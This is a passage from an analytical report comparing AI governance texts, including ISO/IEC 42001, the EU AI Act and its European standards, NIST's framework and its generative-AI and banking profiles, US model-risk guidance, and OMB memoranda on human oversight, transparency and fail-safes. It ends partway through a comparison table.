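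## How ISO standards and certificates compare with what the AI Act requires

A crosswalk can show a company which clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 relate to the AI Act, but meeting those clauses may not satisfy the law. Experts who have compared the two think a certified company would still have a good deal to do to comply. The main reason is that "risk" means different things in the standard and the Act, and an organisation's view of risk affects how much robustness, transparency and human oversight it thinks a system needs.

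### What the assessments found

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), sets out what European standards should contain, based on the final text of the Act and the Commission's request to the standards bodies. It describes the published ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach with the AI Act". International AI standards tend to focus on organisations that use AI and on protecting those organisations' objectives. The Act instead protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals, and it focuses on products, from first design to monitoring after sale. The JRC still thought some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 worth reusing.

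The brief cites a webinar by the European AI Office for its verdict on ISO/IEC 42001, and a 2023 JRC analysis of the European work plan, written before the Act was final, for its broader point about objectives. It doesn't compare the two texts clause by clause, so its finding is an expert judgement about what the texts are for and doesn't show which controls fall short of which articles. The European Commission has since reached the same conclusion, and its *General FAQ* gives the mismatch in goals and definitions as the reason it asked for a new standard on quality management.

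BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared the requirements in more detail in slides for a July webinar. The slides set ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, against Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Neither standard supplies the first item on the slide, a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment. BSI has a commercial interest in pointing out this gap because it also publishes the new European standard, but anyone can check the comparison against Article 17.

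Lawyers found more overlap. LexisNexis' *ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act* (2024) concludes that the standard calls for many similar measures, though the Act is usually narrower and more detailed. The standard does not require cooperation with authorities or use of the CE mark, the label declaring that a product conforms with EU law. LexisNexis says that following the standard might sometimes be enough to meet a legal duty, but warns that an authority might not accept it.

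Comparisons of general procedure find even more agreement. *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes an OECD study of NIST's framework, the ISO/IEC standard on AI risk management and the 2023 text of the Act's Article 9. The OECD found that all three broadly follow the same steps of defining, assessing and treating risks and governing the process. The Act even seemed to lack some organisational measures, such as consulting stakeholders. The similarity in steps is compatible with the JRC's finding, because two organisations can follow the same steps and reach opposite decisions if one is assessing danger to itself and the other danger to its customers.

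Comparisons also depend on which versions of the Act and the standards they use. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis compared early versions, using the proposed Act, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI and a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Both the Act and the standard changed afterwards, so anyone using that comparison needs to recheck it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* cites a 2025 mapping by Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis, which links the Act to international standards through a knowledge graph, a database of connected concepts. A full comparison of controls with legal requirements was still to be done in April 2026, when *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposed checking ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005 systematically against Articles 9 to 15.

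### Two meanings of risk

ISO's general vocabulary defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and ISO/IEC 42001 uses a shorter form of that definition. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that this ties risk to the organisation's own goals and exposures. Article 3 of the Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Article 9 requires providers to consider harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

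Many other requirements depend on this definition. If an organisation counts only its own losses when it assesses risk under ISO/IEC 42001, it may decide that it does not need a person who can override the system or a notice to the people affected.

The ISO definition of risk can also cover other people's interests. If a bank adopted "refuse nobody unfairly" as an objective, a wrongful refusal would count as a risk. Dhiman notes that the standard also requires an impact assessment when a system could greatly affect individuals, groups or society. But the standard leaves others to define unacceptable risk, so an organisation could record a harm in its impact assessment and still accept it.

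The difference is mainly between standards for managing organisations and standards for making safe products, not simply between ISO and Europe. For example, ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" and requires manufacturers to estimate and reduce harm, much as the Act does.

### One hazard under both procedures

Suppose a bank builds its own credit-scoring model, which makes it both provider and deployer under the Act. Each year 600 applicants have recently returned from parental leave. Because their income dipped during leave, the model wrongly refuses 90 of them (15%), compared with 3% of other applicants. The bank loses €200 in profit on each of these 90 refusals, or €18,000 a year, and retraining the model would cost €60,000. The figures are invented.

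| Step | ISO/IEC 42001, if the bank's objectives are purely commercial | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | The bank's profits | Applicants' rights, including freedom from discrimination |
| Size of the risk | €18,000 a year | A 15% chance of wrongful refusal, five times the usual rate |
| Test of acceptability | The bank tolerates losses below €50,000 | The bank must reduce the risk as far as technically feasible, and what remains must be acceptable |
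| Likely decision | Accept the risk and record it | Retrain the model |

Under the ISO procedure, an auditor could find that the bank had followed its own criteria correctly. The impact assessment should bring the 90 applicants to the managers' attention, and the managers might decide to retrain the model, but the standard sets no limit that would force them to. Under the Act, the bank can't accept the hazard merely because it costs the bank little.

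The Act's procedure leaves the provider some discretion too. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels. A bank could declare a 20% rate of wrongful refusal acceptable, but it would have to defend that figure as a judgement about harm to applicants, which is harder than defending a limit on its own losses.

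Other hazards would be rated as more serious under ISO/IEC 42001 than under the Act. For example, if the model approved too many bad loans and cost the bank €3 million, that would be a major risk under the standard but perhaps no risk at all under the Act.

### How a European standard gains legal effect

In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies comment on the drafts during an enquiry and normally hold a formal vote. After a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal. A provider who follows the cited standard gains the presumption of conformity, which the Commission says means that public authorities have to prove that the provider has not complied.

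An annex to each cited standard pairs its clauses with the legal requirements they cover. This crosswalk has legal consequences because a clause missing from the standard can leave a requirement outside the presumption of conformity. According to the JRC, documents containing only guidance cannot give that presumption. ISO/IEC's planned guidance on human oversight therefore cannot provide it.

Adam Leon Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, calls it a common error to treat all European standards as equivalent, since only those written at the Commission's request and cited in the Official Journal give a presumption of conformity. BSI's statements about the new quality management standard, EN 18286, show how easily these stages are confused. Its webinar slides of 21 July 2026 described the standard as not yet cited. Two days later, BSI's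 *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced that the standard provided a presumption of conformity.

Delays led the standards organisations to shorten the process. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional, temporary measure that skips the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. The committee then addresses comments from the enquiry in the next version. A national body might therefore point out that the draft lacks a stop function and have to wait for the second edition to see it added. Meanwhile, if the Commission had cited the first edition, providers following it would already benefit from a presumption of conformity.

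### The European standards in late 2026

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard published to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the standard as in force since 14 October 2026. The standards that deal most directly with robustness, transparency and human oversight are less advanced. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the drafts as they stood in July, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the German comment period for the risk standard.

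| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published; listed as in force since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; German comments closed on 11 November 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft; German comments closed on 7 October 2026 |
| Robustness | Planned in 2025 as prEN 18229-2 | Not on Luxembourg's July list of major drafts |

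Robustness is the hardest of the three terms to follow. When the project on accuracy and robustness began in May 2025, DIN listed it under the number now assigned to transparency. A compliance plan from that year may therefore cite the wrong document for robustness requirements.

EN 18286 was written for Article 17, on quality management, so a provider cannot use it to presume that a system meets the transparency, human oversight and robustness requirements in Articles 13 to 15. The presumption may not cover Article 17 either, because the European Commission's 2025 standardisation request describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15. A provider hoping to rely on EN 18286 for Article 17 should therefore check whether the Official Journal cites the standard, and for which articles.

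The drafters took some ISO definitions unchanged, altered others and replaced a few. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft sent out for comment, records the source of most definitions and what the committee changed, much as NIST does with its "Adapted from" label. Its definition of a process comes from ISO's common text for management standards, with only a note added. Other changes matter more:

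- **Quality:** ISO 9000 defines quality as the degree to which something fulfils requirements, which can include customers' expectations. The draft removes "degree" and adds "regulatory", so quality means meeting the law. A credit model that delighted the bank's managers but broke the Act would have no quality in this sense.
- **Interested party:** The draft keeps ISO's broad definition but adds a note that affected persons are among the interested parties. A bank would find it harder to argue that loan applicants don't count.
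- **Performance:** The draft keeps ISO's "measurable result" for the management system. For the AI system, it uses the Act's definition, the ability to achieve the intended purpose. An organisation would have more trouble counting a safe shutdown as good performance under the second definition, unless stopping safely was part of the system's purpose.

The risk management draft makes the largest change. It replaces ISO's definition of risk with the probability and severity of harm, and states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It covers ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, in an annex that imposes no requirements. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) adds that the draft explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people.

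Part of the same draft depends on prEN 18229-1, which the draft wrongly calls "Logging, transparency and human oversight". In the Luxembourg list, that document covers only logging, while transparency and human oversight have separate parts. If the committee doesn't correct the reference before publication, a provider who follows it will find the rules on keeping records but not those on stopping the system.

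For transparency, the JRC thought ISO's taxonomy could be a solid foundation if it covered risks to individuals and society, with further requirements to make the information understandable to its audience. For human oversight, it wanted criteria for testing whether the chosen measures prevent or reduce harm, with people taking part in the tests where necessary. For robustness, it wanted the standard to define the conditions under which providers test their systems, which would limit their freedom to choose only disturbances that their systems can handle.

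### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 partly because the standards were late. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15 but changes where they apply.

The Commission may now limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for AI in some regulated products, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The regulation also repeats an existing rule that systems meeting the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. That rule doesn't cover the article's robustness requirements.

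Under the change for machinery, most of the Act will no longer apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in machines such as industrial robots. The Commission must instead adapt the Act's requirements by writing rules into the machinery regulation that "reflect" them. If it replaced the power to override a system "in any particular situation" with a power to stop it in an emergency, human oversight would mean less on a factory floor than in a bank. EU legislators tried to prevent this by calling for a consistent level of protection. Readers can compare the two texts once the Commission has written the new rules.

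### What a certificate proves

*LAAF* (2026) reports that accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024–2025 and that evidence of adoption "remains thin". Advice from law firms gives some idea of what companies may have expected from certification. In January 2024, DLA Piper (2024) expected the European organisations to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard, but JTC 21 went on to write EN 18286 for the Act's quality management requirements. The firm's description of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 as evidence of an organisation's responsibility and accountability has held up better. A company that sought certification in the hope of a legal presumption of conformity would not have obtained one, though it would have a useful management system.

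These statements come from firms that sell advice, and they aren't evidence of how buyers or auditors interpret a certificate. The practical danger is that a buyer asks for nothing beyond the certificate. A hospital that bought a triage system because of the vendor's certificate would know that an auditor had checked the vendor's procedures for managing AI, but not whether a nurse could move a patient out of the routine queue. To find out, the hospital would need the system's instructions and test results, and preferably a trial with its own staff.

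ISO and IEC wrote the standard to govern organisations and never offered it as a product certificate, which is a good defence against the JRC's criticism. They published it for use in any country, about six months before the EU adopted the Act. It also covers problems that an assessment of one product can miss. For example, a bank with forty AI systems has to decide who keeps the list of them, who trains the staff and who can order a system withdrawn, even if each system meets the law on its own.

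The European drafters evidently saw some value in this, because the draft of EN 18286 includes an annex matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A certified bank could use the annex to find which existing procedures to keep, but it would still have to redo the risk assessment for each high-risk system, counting the 90 applicants instead of the €18,000.

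## How the NIST framework changes in profiles for generative AI, banks and infrastructure

NIST and others who tailor its framework into a profile choose which parts to build on. The profiles for generative AI and for banks build on the core, the chapter with the numbered outcomes. NIST's sentence about limiting harm to people in unexpected settings is in a different chapter and has no number, so it is easy to leave out. MAP 3.5, on processes for human oversight, is numbered, but not every profile includes it.

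### The Generative AI Profile

NIST published the profile, NIST AI 600-1, in July 2024 for systems that produce text, images and other content. It identifies twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and, by Dhiman's count, suggests more than two hundred actions. As *LAAF* explains, NIST links each action to a function and a numbered outcome in the original framework.

None of the profile's twelve risks is called robustness or transparency, though parts of both appear under other names. Confabulation, in which a system confidently presents false content, is a failure of what the original framework calls validity and reliability. The profile also adds actions on content provenance, or records of where content came from and how it has changed. These actions extend transparency to people who come across a synthetic video but never use the system that made it.

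Human oversight is more prominent in the generative AI profile, because one of its twelve risks is "human-AI configuration". This risk covers people who rely too heavily on a system, distrust it without good reason or treat it as if it were human. Under GOVERN 3.2, the outcome on oversight roles, the profile adds independent evaluation of generative systems. *Human Oversight for Generative AI*, from the newsletter tagcai, describes this as stronger than the original because it covers whether the evaluation is independent and thorough enough to challenge the system, as well as who the reviewer is. Under a second action, organisations reconsider roles throughout the system's life, from testing and content moderation to incident response.

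These additions mostly concern people who examine the system as a whole. Suppose a bank's independent evaluators find that its chatbot misstates overdraft fees in 2% of answers. Their report could lead the bank to fix or withdraw the chatbot, but it wouldn't let an employee watching a live chat correct a wrong answer before the customer acts on it. The profile does help with withdrawal, because its actions under MANAGE 2.4 include setting criteria for deactivating a system.

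The profile has actions for only some of NIST's outcomes. It has none for MAP 3.5, under which organisations define, assess and document their oversight processes. This matters little to an organisation that uses the profile alongside the original framework, as NIST intended. But a company that copied only the profile's actions into a checklist would leave this outcome out.

### A framework for banks and insurers

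In February 2026 the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, developed it with more than 100 financial institutions and took advice from NIST and other agencies. The Treasury's press release, *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, describes it as an adaptation of NIST's framework to the operations, regulation and consumer protection needs of finance.

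The accounting firm KPMG contributed to the Cyber Risk Institute's framework and explains its structure in *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). NIST's framework has three levels: functions, categories and subcategories, which are the numbered outcomes. The institute added a fourth level of 230 control objectives, with 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. A questionnaire determines which objectives apply to a firm. A guidebook explains how to use the framework, and a reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for every objective, or 920 examples of evidence in total. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts the reference guide at more than 400 pages.

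KPMG's example of an objective falls under NIST's GOVERN 1.1, which reads: "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." The institute keeps this sentence and adds an objective that requires "the organization" to identify, monitor and integrate the applicable laws, contracts and sector requirements, and to verify that it still complies as they change. Of the five elements of a requirement, the objective names an actor, which NIST's sentence doesn't, widens what the actor must do, and comes with examples of how to show that the actor has done it.

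The Generative AI Profile repeats GOVERN 1.1 word for word, according to the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025). Numbered outcomes can therefore keep the same wording in two quite different adaptations.

Treasury also released an AI Lexicon, a set of common definitions for banks, regulators and technology suppliers. Its stated focus, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, is on terms that "have a specific meaning" when financial firms use AI. Common definitions can keep a bank and an examiner from misunderstanding each other, but they don't assign duties. Two banks could accept the same definitions and give their loan officers very different powers.

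Both documents are non-binding, as the law firm ZwillGen notes in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), but some guides make the framework sound stricter. *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, from the accounting firm Schneider Downs, introduces its list with the words "required control objectives". A small bank that read only that guide could mistake voluntary advice for a legal duty. Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) states plainly that implementation isn't mandatory.

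### Tracing NIST's harm condition

The institute's matrix links each objective to a NIST outcome and to one main characteristic of trustworthy AI. NIST discusses robustness under "valid and reliable" rather than as a separate characteristic. The harm condition is neither an outcome nor a characteristic, so the matrix can't formally link any objective to it. The guidebook has an appendix on the characteristics, but the matrix shows them only as labels.

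The nearest numbered outcome is MEASURE 2.6, where NIST calls for evidence that a system is safe and can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. Moving from the harm condition to this outcome changes all but one of the five elements:

- **Who is protected:** The harm condition names people, but the outcome names nobody.
- **Under what conditions:** An "unexpected setting" becomes operation beyond the system's knowledge limits, which is close but slightly narrower. A system can be well within its knowledge and still cause harm because someone is using its output for a new purpose.
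- **What must be done or be possible:** Minimising harm becomes failing safely and keeping the remaining risk within the organisation's risk tolerance. A bank might set that tolerance by its own losses.
- **How it is shown:** The outcome adds safety metrics, which the harm condition lacks.

Neither passage names who must act.

NIST's Playbook has another partial substitute. Under the Map function, it suggests considering "unanticipated purposes" along with a system's intended tasks. That could lead designers to build in a safe response, but it doesn't require the finished system to have one.

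The next step in the chain is from outcome to control objective. KPMG, Schneider Downs and FTI Consulting's guide *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026) quote no objective that repeats the harm condition. FTI does list MS-2.4.1, on monitoring a system's performance, which is a useful safeguard but applies only once the system is in use.

Suppose a factory closes and many of its workers start freelancing. A local bank's credit model was trained on applicants with salaries, and it rejects most of the freelancers. Under MS-2.4.1, the bank might notice the extra rejections in its monthly report, and that report would be good evidence of monitoring. NIST's harm condition, however, means the model should have passed the unfamiliar applications to a loan officer from the first day.

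Some banks' documentation seems to have a similar gap. In *NIST AI RMF MAP Function*, a guide for financial firms, Leung (2026) writes that most firms say their model returns a low confidence score for unfamiliar input, but don't specify what happens next. Leung sells compliance templates and gives no figures, so this is a practitioner's impression. A bank could still address the gap by adding a test record that shows where an unfamiliar application went and who decided it.

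The framework also covers insurers, and dropping the harm condition there could put people's safety at risk. If a health insurer's system wrongly refused urgent surgery because it had never encountered the patient's illness, a monthly report would come too late to help the patient.

### Tracing MAP 3.5

NIST's MAP 3.5 ties oversight processes to the policies an organisation has made under the Govern function. *MAP-3.5*, on the compliance site myctrl.tools, reproduces it and explains that it matters because AI systems have moved from supporting human decisions towards making decisions with little human input.

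In the bank framework, the objective FTI names that is closest to MAP 3.5 is GV-3.2.1, on policies for supervising how people and AI work together. It is related to MAP 3.5 but not directly derived from it, because it belongs to GOVERN 3.2, the outcome on roles. Leung's advice on MAP 3.5 and on MAP 2.2, which covers knowledge limits and oversight, is more demanding. She wants banks to record the level of confidence at which a person reviews an output, who that person is, what authority they have to override the model, and how they document an override.

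| Element | NIST, MAP 3.5 | Bank framework, GV-3.2.1 | Leung's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Nobody named | Depends on the attached risk statement, which a firm may tailor | Nobody named |
| Who must act | The organisation | The organisation | A specific reviewer for each model |
| Under what conditions | As the organisation's policies provide | From the adoption stage at which the objective applies | Below a stated level of confidence |
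| What must be done or be possible | Oversight processes exist | Supervision policies exist | The reviewer's authority to override is on record |
| How it is shown | Documentation and assessment | Examples of evidence in the reference guide | Records of overrides and an escalation path |

The requirements get stronger in the later adaptations. The bank described earlier, whose loan officers can't reverse a refusal, would probably satisfy GV-3.2.1 as well as MAP 3.5. An examiner who asked for the record of overrides would find it empty, and would learn on further questioning that the software has no override function. Even Leung's version has a loophole, because a bank could truthfully document that the reviewer has no authority.

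The Cyber Risk Institute sets out its view of human oversight in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The institute argues that generative systems call for continuous monitoring because they can give different outputs under identical conditions. It would give priority to broader governance, checks on the consistency of outputs, monitoring of inputs, and spot-checks by experts. Spot-checks can reveal a pattern of errors, but they don't help customers whose cases the expert didn't pick unless the bank goes back to find them.

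### Transparency as governance and testing

The same response proposes changing what transparency requires. The institute argues that advanced models are so complex that a bank may be unable to show exactly how one reached a decision. It therefore wants regulators to treat governance, testing, monitoring and documentation as the main practical ways to "satisfy transparency objectives". A bank might validate a model's inputs and outputs, introduce it in stages and limit what it may do.

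The technical point is reasonable, and these measures may protect customers better than an unreliable explanation would. But a loan applicant would learn nothing from test results in a bank's internal files. The proposal therefore replaces what banks must do and leaves out the people NIST's definition of transparency covers.

Other laws partly fill this gap. US lenders must notify people when they refuse them credit, and Leung advises banks to check whether a vendor can explain its model's outputs in a form that meets those rules. Lowenstein Sandler reads the bank framework as calling for communication as well as documentation. Someone whose bank used AI to rank complaints, without refusing them anything, would have less legal protection.

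The institute's response also narrows the Generative AI Profile's definition of confabulation to answers that are "completely internally consistent" but factually wrong. NIST's definition includes answers that contradict what the system said earlier in the same conversation. If a chatbot tells a customer that a transfer costs $10 and, two messages later, that it costs $25, that is confabulation under NIST's definition but arguably not under the institute's. A bank that used the institute's definition would report a lower error rate for the same chatbot.

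### Can an early-stage bank miss a dangerous use?

The number of objectives that apply to a firm depends on its stage of AI adoption. FTI and Schneider Downs agree on the number for each of the four stages, and the descriptions below come from KPMG.

| Stage | Use of AI | Objectives that apply | Objectives left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | No part in critical functions or decisions | 21 | 209 |
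| Minimal | Low-risk, non-critical tasks | 126 | 104 |
| Evolving | High-risk applications in production | 193 | 37 |
| Embedded | Wide integration, with autonomous decisions | 230 | 0 |

The stages save banks from wasting resources on controls that don't yet apply to them, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. But a stage describes a whole firm, while a single system can do most of the harm. The AI Act, by contrast, classifies each system by its use.

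The questionnaire guards against this. According to FTI, a firm starts with the statements for the Embedded stage and works down, stopping at the first stage where any of six statements applies. A credit union's only AI might be a system it bought to refuse loans automatically. KPMG's summary of the Embedded stage includes autonomous decisions with sensitive data, so this system alone should make all 230 objectives apply if the credit union answers correctly.

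The right stage may be hard to identify. KPMG's short label for the Evolving stage refers to high-risk applications, but under its fuller description, AI at this stage is not used for critical business decisions. Someone who relied on the label could place the loan system there and skip 37 objectives. A credit union with a small staff would also have an incentive to choose the lower stage.

The imaginary bank in FTI's example is hard to assign to a stage. It has a chatbot that directs customers to the help desk, and it gives all employees access to ChatGPT. FTI thinks the Evolving stage probably doesn't fit, but recommends choosing it anyway because an employee might enter customer data. KPMG's summary of the Minimal stage excludes customer-facing AI, so the chatbot would seem to rule that stage out from the start. The choice of stage determines whether the bank considers 126 objectives or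 193.

A bank also needs to know what AI it has before it can complete the questionnaire, but the framework only assigns the task of building that inventory afterwards, under GV-1.6. The Cyber Risk Institute itself warns of "shadow AI", tools that employees use outside approved processes. If a loan officer has been pasting applications into a public chatbot, the managers filling in the questionnaire may not know, and the bank could end up with 21 objectives when it needs far more. It would be safer to list every tool first, including unofficial ones, and choose the stage based on the most dangerous use.

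### The revised guidance on model risk

Two months after the bank framework came out, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on which banks had based their model checks since 2011. The new guidance, issued on 17 April, is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It is for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The OCC, one of the three regulators, adds that the guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk.

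SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other kinds of AI. If a conventional model scores a loan applicant and a language model writes the refusal letter, the guidance applies to the score but not the letter, even though a false reason in the letter could stop the applicant from correcting a mistake.

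Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a vendor's commentary, quotes the sentence that follows the exclusion in the guidance, under which a bank's own risk management should guide the controls for whatever is excluded. Consumer protection law also still applies. But *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) points out that the main US supervisory framework for models doesn't cover the autonomous agents now entering consumer finance. The voluntary bank framework has become more important for those agents because it is one of the few detailed texts a bank can use.

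Even within its scope, the guidance has limited force. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but will if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies also planned to request information on generative and agentic AI, which could lead to further guidance.

The replacement of SR 11-7 also left the bank framework with an outdated source almost immediately, because KPMG lists SR 11-7 among the texts that informed it. Leung's guide, dated four days after the replacement, still gives SR 11-7 as an example of a rule that may apply to a bank's model. Leung also notes that SR 11-7 didn't explicitly address effects on individuals and society, which the bank framework covers through objectives on demographic analysis and testing for unequal effects.

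*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that NIST's framework and others like it assess institutions and their processes, so compliance does not show whether a particular agent is reliable. A bank could meet all 230 objectives and still need to test how often its payment agent sends money to the wrong account.

### Profiles for general-purpose AI and infrastructure

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, added guidance for developers of powerful models in a 2023 profile for general-purpose AI models, which other companies build into many products. They recommended that developers set thresholds for unacceptable risk, consider misuse as well as intended use, have red teams attack the model to find its weaknesses, and take the results into account when deciding whether to go ahead.

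Like NIST, the Berkeley researchers leave much of the choice of risk tolerance to the developer. But their profile has developers consider severe harm before release, including harm from unintended uses. That is closer to the purpose of NIST's harm condition than a monitoring objective is. The additions are less useful to a bank that buys a finished model, because the bank can't redo most of these steps. The Berkeley researchers have since written a profile for agentic AI.

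NIST's own profile for critical infrastructure was a concept note in April 2026 and had no detailed provisions to compare. The condition about limiting harm would matter a lot there. If a controller at a water-treatment plant receives sensor readings unlike any in its training data, it might keep adding chlorine to maintain performance, but limiting harm might mean holding the dose steady and alerting an operator.

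### Does a profile supplement its base text?

KPMG describes the bank framework as a supplement to existing standards. On this view, a profile's omissions hardly matter, because the original remains available and the profile makes the rest easier to check. NIST deliberately avoided writing a checklist, and the security firm SBS CyberSecurity argues that teams need a way to turn its principles into controls and evidence. Few banks could use NIST's outcomes alone to answer the questions Lowenstein Sandler expects from examiners: who owns each control, which system enforces it and what evidence shows that it works.

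The defence is convincing for the numbered outcomes. The matrix shows NIST's hierarchy and the new objectives on the same page, so a reader can compare them and notice if an objective falls short. The defence is weaker for the harm condition. The framework cites NIST as its foundation, but the sentence stating the condition is not in the matrix, and a reader would have to look it up in the chapter on trustworthy AI.

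Nobody seems to have measured how many users do that, but practitioners' guides suggest that people use the two texts for different purposes. Leung advises banks to start with the bank framework's objectives and consult NIST for the concepts behind them. SBS CyberSecurity likewise describes NIST as providing a common language and the bank framework as the operational playbook. A risk officer with 193 objectives to work through would have little time to consult NIST, especially if examiners ask only about the objectives.

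KPMG's list of the texts behind the bank framework includes "NIST AI 600-1 (AI RMF 1.0)", which combines the number of the Generative AI Profile with the name of the original framework. A reader who looked up the number would find actions for chatbots and image generators, not NIST's account of robustness.

NIST is also revising the original framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* numbers minor revisions after the decimal point, as in 1.1, and provides for a table to record every change. A profile's maintainers can use that table to see what they need to reconsider. Until they update the profile, a bank working from the 230 objectives could miss an improvement in the original. For example, if NIST turned the harm condition into a numbered outcome, it would reach the bank's checklist only after the Cyber Risk Institute had written objectives for it.

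## How governments rewrite frameworks in orders, guidance and statutes

US federal agencies must follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies run, whereas a bank can ignore a voluntary profile. Changing a phrase in a binding text can change whether officials must act. Governments also change wording on purpose, for example after an election, so distinguishing deliberate revisions from accidental changes in meaning during editing takes some care.

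### US rules for agencies' own use of AI

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) required agencies to stop using AI that did not meet its minimum practices. Under President Trump, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025).

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace much of M-24-10 to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House white paper. President Biden had also told OMB to draw on NIST's framework. But NIST lets each organisation choose how much risk to accept, while OMB named the effects on people that agencies had to manage. Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she has first-hand knowledge of both texts and also a stake in them.

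The wording on testing changed with each document. The Blueprint treated existing human performance as the minimum a system should meet, both before and after deployment. M-24-10's testing passage dropped that baseline but kept the advice that test conditions should mirror real ones as closely as possible. It added that an agency should not use the AI unless tests showed it would deliver its benefits with the risks sufficiently reduced. M-25-21 calls for testing and risk plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes". An agency could meet that wording by testing on tidy historical records, which M-24-10 discouraged.

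M-24-10 distinguished "rights-impacting" AI, which significantly affected matters such as civil liberties, housing or benefits, from "safety-impacting" AI, which could significantly affect things like human life or critical infrastructure. M-25-21 merges the two into "high-impact" AI. Friedler and Selbst think the new category covers largely the same systems, although the list of uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact no longer includes election infrastructure, a range of education systems, emotion detection or child custody recommendations. These uses can still count as high-impact under the general definition.

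The merger also widened access to appeals, which M-24-10 required only for people affected by rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 extends appeals to all high-impact AI, "when appropriate".

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Required "when immediate human intervention is not practicable" | Required "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| Staff training | Must help operators "combat" problems "such as automation bias" | Must help operators "manage associated risks" |
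| Notice | Agencies must "notify individuals" when AI leads to an adverse decision about them | No such practice |
| Opt-out | People can choose a human alternative "where practicable" | No such practice, except in pilots |
| Human review | At least once a year | "Periodic", and "where feasible" |

The change to the fail-safe requirement is easy to miss because both versions contain the word "practicable" and end with the same phrase about minimising "the risk of significant harm". Suppose an agency uses AI to control the gates of a dam, and the system sometimes has to act within two seconds, too fast for an operator to approve the action. Under M-24-10, the system needed a fail-safe for that reason. Under M-25-21, the agency must still provide "suitable" oversight, but it could argue that a fail-safe is impracticable or doesn't fit its existing practices. The newer wording is broader in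 one way, since it also covers systems that a human could stop in time, but agencies could use it to justify omitting a fail-safe where one matters most for safety.

M-24-10 also required agencies to tell people likely to be affected by an AI-based service that AI was in use. M-25-21 provides for individual notice only in pilot programmes, where people should be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice. A veteran might therefore be told about a fraud-detection system during its pilot but not after the agency had adopted it. If the system then stopped her benefits, she could still appeal, but she might not know to ask whether it had confused her with somebody else.

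| Element | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | The public, with special attention to underserved communities | The public | Narrowed |
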